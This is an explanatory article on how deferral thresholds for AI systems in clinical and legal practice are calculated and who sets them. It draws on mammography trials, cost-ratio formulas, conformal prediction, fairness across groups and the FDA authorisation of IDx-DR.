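# Who sets deferral thresholds for AI systems in clinical and legal practice

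## What is a deferral threshold?

A deferral threshold is the score at which an AI system stops acting on a case and passes it to a person. Hospitals, law firms and banks use software that scores each scan, document or loan application, and somebody has to decide at which score the software's answer is good enough. A statistician can work out most of the consequences of each choice, but deciding which consequences are acceptable is a judgment that tends to depend on who makes it.

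Breast screening is a simple example. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of mammograms show no cancer. Between 2022 and 2024, a team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, tested a different arrangement on 31,301 women, in which a commercial program, Transpara, scored each mammogram. Mammograms in the program's low-risk class counted as normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. According to Allegretto's trade-press report on the trial, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with ordinary double reading, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The share of screened women called back for tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

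All those figures depend partly on the cutoff for "low risk". With a lower cutoff, the radiologists would have read more mammograms. The figures also depend on the rest of the workflow. For example, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the call-back rate fell by 20.5% in the Danish Capital Region, which already uses AI in its screening programme.

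### The terms, worked through on 1,000 invented mammograms

The numbers in this table are made up. They include 20 cancers in 1,000 mammograms so that the counts come out whole, which is about three times the real rate. BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, detected cancer in 0.63% of screenings in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). For simplicity, the software gives only five different scores.

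| Score | Mammograms with this score | Cancers among them | Mammograms with this score or lower | Cancers among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 3 | 800 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 150 | 6 | 950 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 4 | 990 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 20 |

The left-hand column shows the *confidence score*, which may or may not be a true probability. In this example, it is a true probability, since 4% of the mammograms scored 0.04 show cancer (six of 150). This agreement between scores and observed frequencies is called *calibration*.

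Real scores often can't be read this way. Mammography tools commonly use a scale of 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, as *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (2025) notes, and a 7 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70% chance of cancer. A decimal score can look like a probability without being one. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates cancer risk, on 114,229 past mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. Of the 29,009 that scored above 0.20, 641 (2.2%) showed cancer within a year, whereas more than 20% would be expected to if the score were the probability of cancer in that year.

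Calibration can also hold on average and fail in places. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, describe a family of models that pick an answer from a list and attach a confidence to it. One version's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on average, but by 7.5 points on questions of knowledge. (Its score measures how sure the model is of its own answer, so a user would let it act on high scores. In screening, the score measures the risk of cancer, and the software acts alone on low ones.)

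With a deferral threshold of 0.02, the software clears the 800 mammograms that score below it, and radiologists read the other 200. *Coverage*, the share of cases the system handles itself, is 80%. Four of the 800 cleared mammograms show cancer, so the *accepted-case error rate*, the share of those cases the system gets wrong, is 0.5%. *Sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the software flags, is 80% (16 of 20 cancers). *Specificity*, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is 81% (796 of 980).

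Sensitivity and specificity together make up the *operating point*, which depends on both the threshold and the population. A retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations, discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), estimated that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In the San Francisco data, a threshold that cut radiologists' reading by the same 70% would have missed 125 of the 716 cancers they had caught, or 17%. The two analyses differed in software, images (three-dimensional in Norway, two-dimensional for Mirai) and the women screened. Their coverage was about the same, so coverage alone could not have shown the difference in missed cancers.

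### What moving the line costs

Lowering the threshold in the table from 0.02 to 0.005 means the software clears only 500 mammograms. It misses one cancer instead of four, but the radiologists have to read 500 mammograms instead of 200. Raising the threshold to 0.07 leaves them just 50 to read, but the software then clears ten women with cancer, half of all those who have it. The share of cleared mammograms with a missed cancer grows as the threshold rises. The first 500 cleared include one cancer, the next 300 include three, and the next 150 include six.

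When a disease is rare, the accepted-case error rate is a poor guide to how many cases the software misses. With the threshold at 0.07, the rate is still only 1.1%, even though the software misses half of the cancers. Its maker could truthfully advertise that about 99% of cleared mammograms are free of cancer.

The San Francisco data show the same pattern. At a threshold of 0.05, 36% of mammograms would have gone unread. Of these, 49 showed cancer, and the radiologists, who had read every mammogram at the time, had caught 30 of them. At 0.20, the unread share rises to 75% and includes 223 cancers, of which the radiologists had caught 141. Among the first 41,127 unread mammograms, about one in 1,370 would have been a cancer that the radiologists had caught, compared with about one in 400 among the next 44,093.

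Radiologists might make up some of that loss, because with fewer and more suspicious mammograms to read, they may spot cancers they would otherwise have overlooked. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that if radiologists caught 30% of those cancers, the 0.05 threshold would add no missed cancers overall. But they chose 30% for illustration and say the true rate is unknown. At 10%, the lowest of the four rates they modelled, about 17 additional cancers would still be missed.

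Having a person read everything is also a choice of threshold, and it has its own errors. The San Francisco radiologists read everything, missed 148 of 864 cancers and called back 9,176 women who had none. With the threshold at 0.20, the software would have spared 5,803 of those women a frightening letter and some tests, and removed three quarters of the reading, but 141 cancers would have been found later. The data can't settle whether that trade is worthwhile, though most people would probably say no. At 0.05, the software would have prevented 2,444 needless call-backs and 30 cancers would have been found later, which makes the answer less obvious.

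Reading is only part of the workload. Hovda and colleagues estimate that replacing one of the two readers with AI would cut Norway's screen-reading from 6.5 to 3.3 person-years of radiologists' work a year. If the call-back rate also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the follow-up examinations would take an extra 4.6 person-years, more than the reading time saved.

How much human review it takes to meet a given standard also depends on how well the AI's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, sending an audit to human review whenever the agent's stated confidence fell below a threshold. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, however, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases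 and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%.

### Abstaining, deferring, alerting and sorting

People use "the AI flags the difficult cases" for at least four arrangements, and a threshold does a different job in each.

*Abstention* means giving no answer. A model can be trained to abstain, as when Allahyar and colleagues taught their models to choose "I don't know" from the list of options on knowledge questions. The application that runs the model can also discard any answer below a set confidence. On one benchmark, accepting every answer from Allahyar and colleagues' model gave 81.5% accuracy, while accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 kept 68% of them and gave 95.0% accuracy. The model's maker determines through training when it picks "I don't know", but the organisation that runs the application can change its confidence threshold without retraining the model.

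*Deferral* is abstention in which a named person takes over the case, so an evaluation should also count that person's mistakes. Konuk, Welch and colleagues made this point in 2024 in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. If an evaluation counts only the errors on cases the software answers, more abstention keeps improving the score, and a system that never answers scores best. The researchers also counted doctors' errors, using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors assessing each examination. Referring the software's least certain cases to doctors improved the joint result up to a point. Further referrals made it worse, because doctors were then taking over cases that the software handled better.

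An *alert* goes to a person who was deciding anyway. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening. In two of them, the software only displayed its marks and scores while radiologists read every examination. Coverage in such a set-up is zero. If an alert has a threshold, moving it changes how often the software interrupts the radiologist, but a radiologist still reads the mammogram when an alert is missed. The Swedish MASAI trial, also in the review, was similar. The score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram (two for the top score of 10, one for the rest), but a person looked at all of them.

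*Three-band sorting* needs two thresholds. A lender's software might approve the safest applications, send the middle ones to a loan officer and refuse the riskiest. A Danish simulation in the same review applied this method to mammograms scored on Transpara's ten-point scale. The software cleared women with scores below 5 and called back those with scores above 9.989, while two radiologists read every mammogram in between. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.50 in the invented table, the software would clear 800 women, call back ten without a radiologist's opinion, and leave 190 mammograms for radiologists to read. On its own, it would miss four cancers and make four needless call-backs, and whoever sets the thresholds has to weigh one kind of error against the other.

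### Who might choose the number

The research teams in the review by Sossavi and colleagues chose their thresholds in several ways. Three kept the maker's default cut-off, and four used a value fixed beforehand on outside data. Two worked backwards from a goal. A Swedish team started from workload and set its threshold so that the software would clear about half of all examinations. An American team started from missed cancers and set its threshold just low enough that the software would not clear any cancer radiologists had caught in a validation set.

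Outside research, more parties have a claim to set the threshold. The maker knows the software best and has usually run the largest tests of it. A regulator acts for people who can't inspect the product themselves, and can hold competing makers to one standard. The deploying organisation (the hospital, firm, court or bank that uses the system) knows its own cases, equipment and staffing. Hovda and colleagues think that screening thresholds may need tailoring to local cancer rates, the women's age and breast density, the machines and the radiologists' experience, and *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) warns that software developed on unrepresentative images may be less accurate in use. The individual professional is responsible for the patient or client and may know something that the score leaves out. In a lawsuit, the opposing party receives only the documents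 that the other side's cut-off lets through, so it has an obvious interest in where that cut-off is set, and the court has to decide if the two sides can't agree.

The person whose case is being decided seldom has a say in the threshold. Surveys cited by Sossavi and colleagues found that the public supports AI in screening as long as human oversight and accuracy are preserved, which is at least an opinion about coverage. But a woman who goes for a mammogram does not ordinarily learn that a threshold exists or which side of it her case fell on.

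## How is a threshold calculated, and which parts are value judgments?

Choosing a deferral threshold means weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of having a person review the case. Once someone has assigned numbers to both, the threshold can be calculated. The engineer C. K. Chow published the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), after earlier work on machines that read printed characters.

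### Chow's rule

Say that a wrong answer costs C_E, a human review costs C_R, and the software has a probability p of being wrong about a particular case. If the software acts, the expected cost is p × C_E. If it defers, the cost is C_R. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

p > C_R / C_E

If an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the software should defer whenever it is more than 5% likely to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, it would answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 95%, answer "no" when it is below 5%, and defer in between. If a review is more than half as bad as an error, the software would never defer, because the more likely of two answers is never more than 50% likely to be wrong.

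Applied to the 1,000 invented mammograms, a ratio of 20 gives an uncomfortable result. The software would clear the 950 mammograms that score below 0.05 and miss ten of the 20 cancers. By the rule's own accounting this is the cheapest option. Ten misses at 20 each plus 50 readings come to 250, whereas a threshold of 0.02 comes to 280. Anyone who finds it unacceptable to miss half of the cancers must think that a missed cancer costs more than 20 readings. A threshold of 0.02 corresponds to a ratio of 50, though with only five different scores, any ratio between 25 and 100 leads to the same choice. (These sums leave out needless call-backs and assume that radiologists catch every cancer they read.)

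Chow also worked out how errors and reviews trade off as the threshold moves, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) discusses. For a small change in the threshold, the number of errors avoided per extra review equals the threshold. At 5%, the next 100 reviews prevent about five errors, which just justifies the reviews if one error counts as much as 20 reviews. Lowering the threshold further would prevent fewer errors per extra review.

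The rule needs p to be a true probability, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows those probabilities exactly in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the scores only have to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. For example, if a review is weighted a fifth as heavily as an error, the software answers "yes" to anything above 0.8, whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Scores as far from the observed cancer rate as Mirai's were in San Francisco may not meet even this requirement.

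Chow's rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer has a 3% chance of getting the same case wrong, and an error is treated as 20 times as bad as a review, deferring is worthwhile only when the software is more than 8% likely to be wrong.

### When one kind of error is worse

In medicine, a missed disease and a false alarm rarely cost the same. Call their costs C_FN (for a false negative) and C_FP (for a false positive), and let p now be the probability that the patient has the disease. Leaving the patient unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

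p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, the default in much software.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the relative harms a threshold implies. Iscoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, tested a model at a threshold of 42.3% because earlier research had found that half of primary care clinicians would treat a suspected infection at that probability. A clinician who is undecided about treatment at 42.3% implicitly judges a missed infection to be about 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

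Some methods weight misses against false alarms without anyone choosing the ratio, though the ratio might still be reasonable. A common one, Youden's index, sets the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest, and papers often call the result "optimal". With calibrated scores, this amounts to flagging everyone whose risk is above average, so the ratio depends only on how common the disease is. Where 29% of people have the condition, a miss counts as 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Where 0.63% do, roughly the rate in Norwegian breast screening, a miss counts as nearly 160 times as bad.

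*Decision curve analysis* leaves the ratio open and calculates how useful a model would be at each possible value. At a threshold t, the model's *net benefit* is

(true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of people

The factor t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm of a miss. Multiplying the number of false alarms by this factor converts them into an equivalent number of missed cases, and net benefit is the number of cases found minus that result. An analyst compares the model's net benefit with that of flagging everyone and of flagging no one.

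*Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* (Kodama, Ohnuma and colleagues, 2026) reports the net benefit of a model meant to help towns in Akita, Japan, decide which older residents to invite for a 20-minute cognitive test. The model uses check-up data such as walking speed, age and education to estimate the probability of mild cognitive impairment, a state between normal ageing and dementia. At a threshold of 0.25, which means counting a missed case as three times as bad as an unnecessary test, the model's net benefit was 0.113, compared with 0.047 for testing everybody. Below about 0.15, which means counting a missed case as roughly six or more times as bad, the model had no advantage over testing everybody. A town that considers a missed case ten times as bad as an unnecessary test would therefore gain nothing by using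 the model instead of testing everybody.

### Working back from staff time

In Akita, however, the number of staff determined the threshold. Kodama and colleagues tried their model on 795 people, 227 of whom had mild cognitive impairment. The staff hours in the table are based on 20 minutes per test.

| Threshold | People referred | Cases found | Cases missed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
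| 0.50 | 92 | 61 | 166 | 31 |
| 0.321 | 308 | 137 | 90 | 103 |
| 0.169 | 600 | 203 | 24 | 200 |
| Test everybody | 795 | 227 | 0 | 265 |

Most of the participating towns can carry out 300 to 350 tests per round of check-ups, so only the threshold of 0.321 made full use of their capacity without exceeding it. At that threshold the model misses 40% of cases, which Kodama and colleagues consider acceptable only if the towns repeat the check-ups every year. Referring 308 people at random would have found about 88 cases, so the model does better than chance.

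Going from 308 referrals to 600 would find another 66 cases, at about an hour and a half of staff time per case found. That doesn't seem like much time for finding someone in the early stages of cognitive decline, and a town might well fund it if asked. Under the cost-ratio formula, a threshold of 0.321 treats a missed case as only about twice as bad as an unnecessary test. Whoever set the staffing budget probably never considered that ratio, even though the budget determined it.

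Kodama and colleagues advise towns with less capacity not to use the model, because they say it has no advantage at thresholds below 0.15. But a low threshold means more referrals, so that reason applies to towns with more capacity. A town with fewer staff would need a higher threshold and would have to accept missing more people.

Other teams set out to limit the workload from the start. Namaganda, Gennatas and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda*, proposed flagging the 5% of patients whose treatment was most likely to have stopped suppressing the virus. In a test on 6,677 patients, their model flagged 325, about 110 of them correctly. Those 110 were only about a quarter of the patients whose virus was not suppressed, but the rest would still have their routine viral load tests, so a miss would usually mean a delay. A top-5% rule depends on how well the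 scores rank patients, and their calibration hardly matters.

*Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (Li, Iscoe and colleagues, 2026) describes software that alerts staff at three American emergency departments to patients who may have opioid use disorder, so that staff can offer them treatment and a place in a trial. Li and colleagues chose a threshold that would keep alerts few and mostly correct. The software flagged 3.26% of visits, about 77 a day, and physicians who reviewed a sample agreed with 89% of the flags. Li and colleagues estimate that the model finds only 40% of patients with the disorder (with a wide margin of error, from 24% to 64%). They added simpler triggers to catch some of the others, such as an ambulance crew giving naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

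### Capping the error rate

A hospital may prefer to set the error rate it will tolerate and have the software act on as many cases as that rate allows. One way to do this is *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk proposed. It compares each new case with past cases whose correct answers are known, and measures how unusual the new case would be if a given answer were true. With enough past cases, the resulting error rates hold whatever model made the predictions. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* gives the main condition, which is that new cases must come from the same population as the past ones. This condition often fails at a new hospital.

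*Act or Defer*, a paper from Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard, describes StratCP, a method that applies this to the choice between acting and deferring. The user sets an error limit, for example that on average no more than 5% of the diagnoses the software acts on should be wrong. StratCP compares the model's confidence in each patient's diagnosis with its confidence on labelled cases from the same setting, and selects as many patients for action as the limit allows. For everyone else, it gives the doctor a short list of possible diagnoses, which should include the correct one 95% of the time. It calibrates these lists only on past cases it would also have deferred, because deferred cases tend to be harder.

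Treating the two groups separately kept StratCP within the 5% error budget when the laboratory predicted from microscope slides whether brain tumours carried a mutation in the IDH gene. Of its confident "mutant" calls, 4.6% were wrong, compared with 9.6% for ordinary conformal prediction. The ordinary method's guarantee covers all patients taken together, so errors can accumulate among those on whom doctors act. In a test with 39 categories of eye condition, both methods stayed within the budget, but StratCP allowed action on about 119 patients and the ordinary method on about 98. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate that acting on slides alone could save $1,650 and almost nine days of laboratory time for each patient with a common type of brain tumour, though they list prospective trials as future work.

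An error budget of 5% can be worthless for a rare disease. Software could clear all 1,000 of the invented mammograms unread and still meet it. Unlike Chow's rule, which limits the risk of each accepted case, the budget limits only the average error among them, so software can accept some very doubtful cases if it also accepts many easy ones. Whoever sets the budget needs to know how common the disease is and which kind of error the budget counts.

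A hospital can also adjust an existing decision rule to meet a limit on risk. Joshi (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, used scores to choose which decisions to change. In tests that included diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays, this method met or nearly met the limit and kept many more of the original decisions than changing them at random.

### Deferring where the person does better

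None of these methods checks whether the person who takes over a case is likely to do better. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that does. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates, for every score, how often the software and the clinicians are right about patients with the disease and patients without it. It then defers to clinicians in the score ranges where it estimates they do better. A weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.

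Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. The system deferred some cases to the usual two readers, with a third opinion where needed. At one setting, it could match the readers' cancer detection while cutting call-backs from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. A second setting, chosen to find more cancers, had a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 95.1%, compared with 68.3% and 96.9% at the first. Among the women in the test, the second setting would find about 11 more cancers and cause about 460 more needless call-backs. Choosing λ therefore meant deciding whether finding one more cancer was worth about 40 needless call-backs.

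The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using images of 23,954 people in Dhaka. With three of the products, deferring some cases to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. With the other two, the strongest of the five, it didn't help. To find out whether a better rule might have helped, the researchers gave CoDoC up to ten separate deferral ranges and trained it on the test cases. Even with that advantage, it barely improved on the software alone. Both products were more accurate than the radiologists overall, and there was no range of scores in which the radiologists were reliably better. On this evidence, a clinic using either product would not get more accurate results by sending uncertain X-rays to a radiologist, though doing so may reassure people.

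The test covers only rules that use the software's score. A rule with more information might do better, though the evidence so far is thin. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, had one language model look for drug side effects in 500 medical sentences and pass some to a second model. Their rule, which considered the sentence's wording as well as the first model's confidence, reached 0.928 on F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms. A plain confidence threshold reached 0.921, and a gap that small on 500 sentences could easily be chance. Deferral helped even though the second model was much worse overall (0.765, against 0.911 for the first), because it only had to be better on the 7% of sentences it received. A 2025 system for staging liver disease, described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, similarly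 combined radiologists, who were better at recognising cirrhosis, with a model that was better at recognising early scarring.

Deferral may also change how well people perform. CoDoC's estimates came from readers who saw the usual mix of cases, but a reviewer in a working system sees only the cases the software defers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that standard methods of learning when to defer can send people disproportionately many cases from rarer categories. In an experiment with 226 participants, they found that these unbalanced batches can bias people's judgment and lead to worse decisions.

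### Can a maker supply scores and leave the judgment to others?

A cost ratio, an error budget, a limit on staff time and a value of λ all depend on somebody's priorities. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave such choices to others. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that they can't. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want better evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is called *inductive risk*.

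Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let the people who act on it judge how bad each kind of error would be. No single standard of acceptance would suit every use, because the same evidence about a batch of polio vaccine might be good enough for treating animals but not children. A maker who followed Jeffrey's advice would sell software that gives calibrated scores and no threshold, and each hospital would put its own judgments about errors into the formula.

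Rudner had anticipated this reply. Anyone who states that a probability is 30% also accepts the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure. This is a practical problem in Akita. Kodama and colleagues judged their model well calibrated because its calibration slope was 1.048, where 1 is perfect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.36, and somebody has to decide whether that is good enough to rely on. Two other models they built from the same data had slopes of 1.58 and would need correcting first.

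Heather Douglas raised a more serious difficulty for Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), where she argued that value judgments enter long before anyone reports a result. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes false alarms more likely, while not counting them makes misses more likely. Any probability the researchers later report depends on that choice.

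Developers make the same kind of choice when they label the data that a model learns from. In Akita, a person counted as impaired if they scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the norm for their age and education. A cut-off of 1.0 would have labelled many more people as impaired, and one of 2.0 would have included only the more severe cases. Li and colleagues trained their model to recognise patients with more than 250 diagnostic codes for opioid use disorder on file, because they wanted few false positives among their examples. They acknowledge that patients with the disorder who have had little contact with the health system are the most likely to be mislabelled and then missed. A hospital could lower the alert threshold, but that wouldn't teach the model to recognise these patients.

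So a maker can leave one large judgment to the hospital, namely how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, provided that the scores are calibrated for the patients the hospital will use them on. The judgments behind the labels are already built into the product. Makers may have to choose a threshold anyway. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* notes that developers who want approval for clinical use must supply performance figures that can't be calculated without one.

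### One threshold, different groups

A threshold that works well on average can work badly for some of the people it covers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that abstain below a confidence threshold on five image and text datasets. Raising the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate overall on all five datasets. For the group on which each model had been least accurate, the gains were smaller or uneven, and on one set of photographs that group's accuracy fell steadily.

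Abstaining when unsure can make a model less accurate on the cases it still answers. Suppose a model is right about 40 of 100 patients, and is unsure about 50 of them, half of whom it has right. If it abstains on those 50, it has 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones left, so its accuracy drops from 40% to 30%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetrical distributions of confidence, accuracy rises with the threshold if the model starts out right more than half the time, and falls if it doesn't.

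A model can be that wrong about a group when it has learned a shortcut. In one of the five sets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid through a tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. Training the models to do as well as possible on their worst group removed most of the problem, but developers can do this only if they know which group each training example belongs to.

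Abstention can also make a model look fairer than it is. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) points out that a group's error rate may be low because the model rarely answered for that group. Evaluations should therefore report each group's coverage alongside its errors. Coverage also matters in itself, because models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data. This is one reason *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) rejects the idea that deferring uncertain cases to people is a neutral fix.

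Later work on chest X-rays suggests that much of the difference between racial groups arises at the threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, compared 117 models at two hospitals. No model at either hospital differed significantly by race in how well it ranked X-rays with a finding above those without. With one threshold for everybody, however, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at the other, typically by six. Some groups' scores were higher overall, so the same threshold produced a different balance of false positives and missed findings in each group.

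A hospital could respond by setting a separate threshold for each group. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining this option before retraining a model, but they didn't test it. Whether separate thresholds are right depends partly on why the scores differ. If one group's scores overstate its risk, a separate threshold corrects for that error. If the scores are accurate and the disease is more common in that group, the cost-ratio formula gives the same threshold for everyone, and the false-positive rates will still differ. The hospital would then have to choose between equal error rates and equal treatment of patients with equal risk.

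Iscoe and colleagues tried a third approach with their model for urinary tract infections, using records of 149,449 emergency visits. They lowered a single threshold one percentage point at a time until the model missed infections less often than physicians had in every group of patients, defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. That happened at 28%, where the model also gave fewer false diagnoses than the physicians in every group. They present the threshold as an analytic exercise, not a recommended policy. By the study's own definitions, the physicians had missed 37% of infections, so a model could pass this test and still miss many of them. The comparison covered only the 19 groups with at least 2,000 patients. American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who accounted for 488 of the visits, were too few to form a group, so the rule didn't require the model to outperform physicians for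 them specifically.

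## Who has set the thresholds in authorised medical devices?

Researchers working on past records can try many thresholds because no patient's care depends on the result. A product needs a fixed threshold before it is used on patients, but there is no agreed way to choose one. In February 2026, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how to determine the threshold at which software may clear a mammogram without a human reading it. Several kinds of people have set these thresholds, sometimes for the same product.

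| Who holds the setting | Example | The setting |
|---|---|---|
| The maker, with a regulator's authorisation | IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease | A locked threshold for disease, and a separate check on image quality |
| The maker, through defaults | Two chest X-ray products compared in Ankara | Default thresholds that the hospital's researchers could not recalibrate for both products |
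| The user | An early version of Transpara, for mammograms | The score above which the software marks a suspicious spot (60 out of 100 by default) |
| An earlier study | Lunit's Insight MMG, for mammograms | A score of 40 out of 100 |
| A trial team | Transpara in the Swedish MASAI trial | A second radiologist for mammograms that score 10 out of 10 |
| A study inside a national programme | Vara MG in the German PRAIM study | About 60% of mammograms tagged as normal, and alerts on 1.5% |

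### IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best when a doctor finds the damage early. IDx-DR, made by a company in Iowa, lets primary care clinics test for this damage. Staff take two photographs of each eye and send them to the company's server, where the software returns one of three results: "more than mild" retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient quality. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the product in April 2018. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe it as the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency had allowed to diagnose without a clinician checking the images.

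IDx paid for the trial that led to the authorisation. The software's threshold was set before the trial began, and an outside firm locked the system and kept IDx away from it until the data were final. The company therefore could not try several thresholds on the trial's patients and report the best one.

The FDA advised on the trial's design and endpoints, and its influence came through the performance targets, which were a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 82.5%. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), these figures reflected both regulatory requirements and the number of patients the company expected to enrol.

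Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Of these, 819 had both a result from the software and a grading from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

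Both figures beat the targets, but the statistical test compared them with lower values, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the 85% target.

Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 (4.3%) had more than mild retinopathy. That share would differ in an ordinary clinic, because the trial had recruited extra people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Among the 500 participants recruited without this step, 19% (97) had the disease, compared with 24% overall. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 3.3% of the people cleared in such a group would have it.

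The FDA judged both kinds of error tolerable. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so repeat screening offers further chances to catch a missed case. A false alarm sends someone to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The cost-ratio formula uses these judgments about harm, and here the FDA made them for every clinic in the country. IDx's application included no specific information about patients' views.

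The third result, "insufficient quality", has a threshold of its own. A separate algorithm checks the focus, colour balance, exposure and field of view. If the photographs fail, the operator may try up to three times, then dilate the patient's pupils with drops and try up to three times more. About a quarter of participants needed the drops. After all this, the software still gave no diagnosis for 33 of the 852 people whom the reading centre had graded, and ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. (In places, the FDA's summary puts the number without a diagnosis at 38.)

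This is a deferral because the product's warnings tell the clinic to retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye care provider. According to the warnings, patients who still get no result after dilation may have a sight-threatening disease or a cataract.

The headline accuracy figures exclude these 33 people. If clinics had referred all of them to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) would have been referred, compared with 173 (83%, below the target) if clinics had referred none. How well the system works therefore depends partly on whether busy clinics follow up patients who have no diagnosis.

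The FDA also attached conditions to the authorisation, called special controls, that apply to all devices of this type. A maker has to report sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, measure how much the output varies between operators and cameras, and train users to take good photographs. It also needs a written protocol stating how large a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. IDx's protocol covered changes that would alter the number of false positives or false negatives, and a large enough change would require a new submission to the FDA. The agency authorised the software for one camera model, the Topcon NW400. A later version, described by Innolitics (2022), kept the same camera and the same three results.

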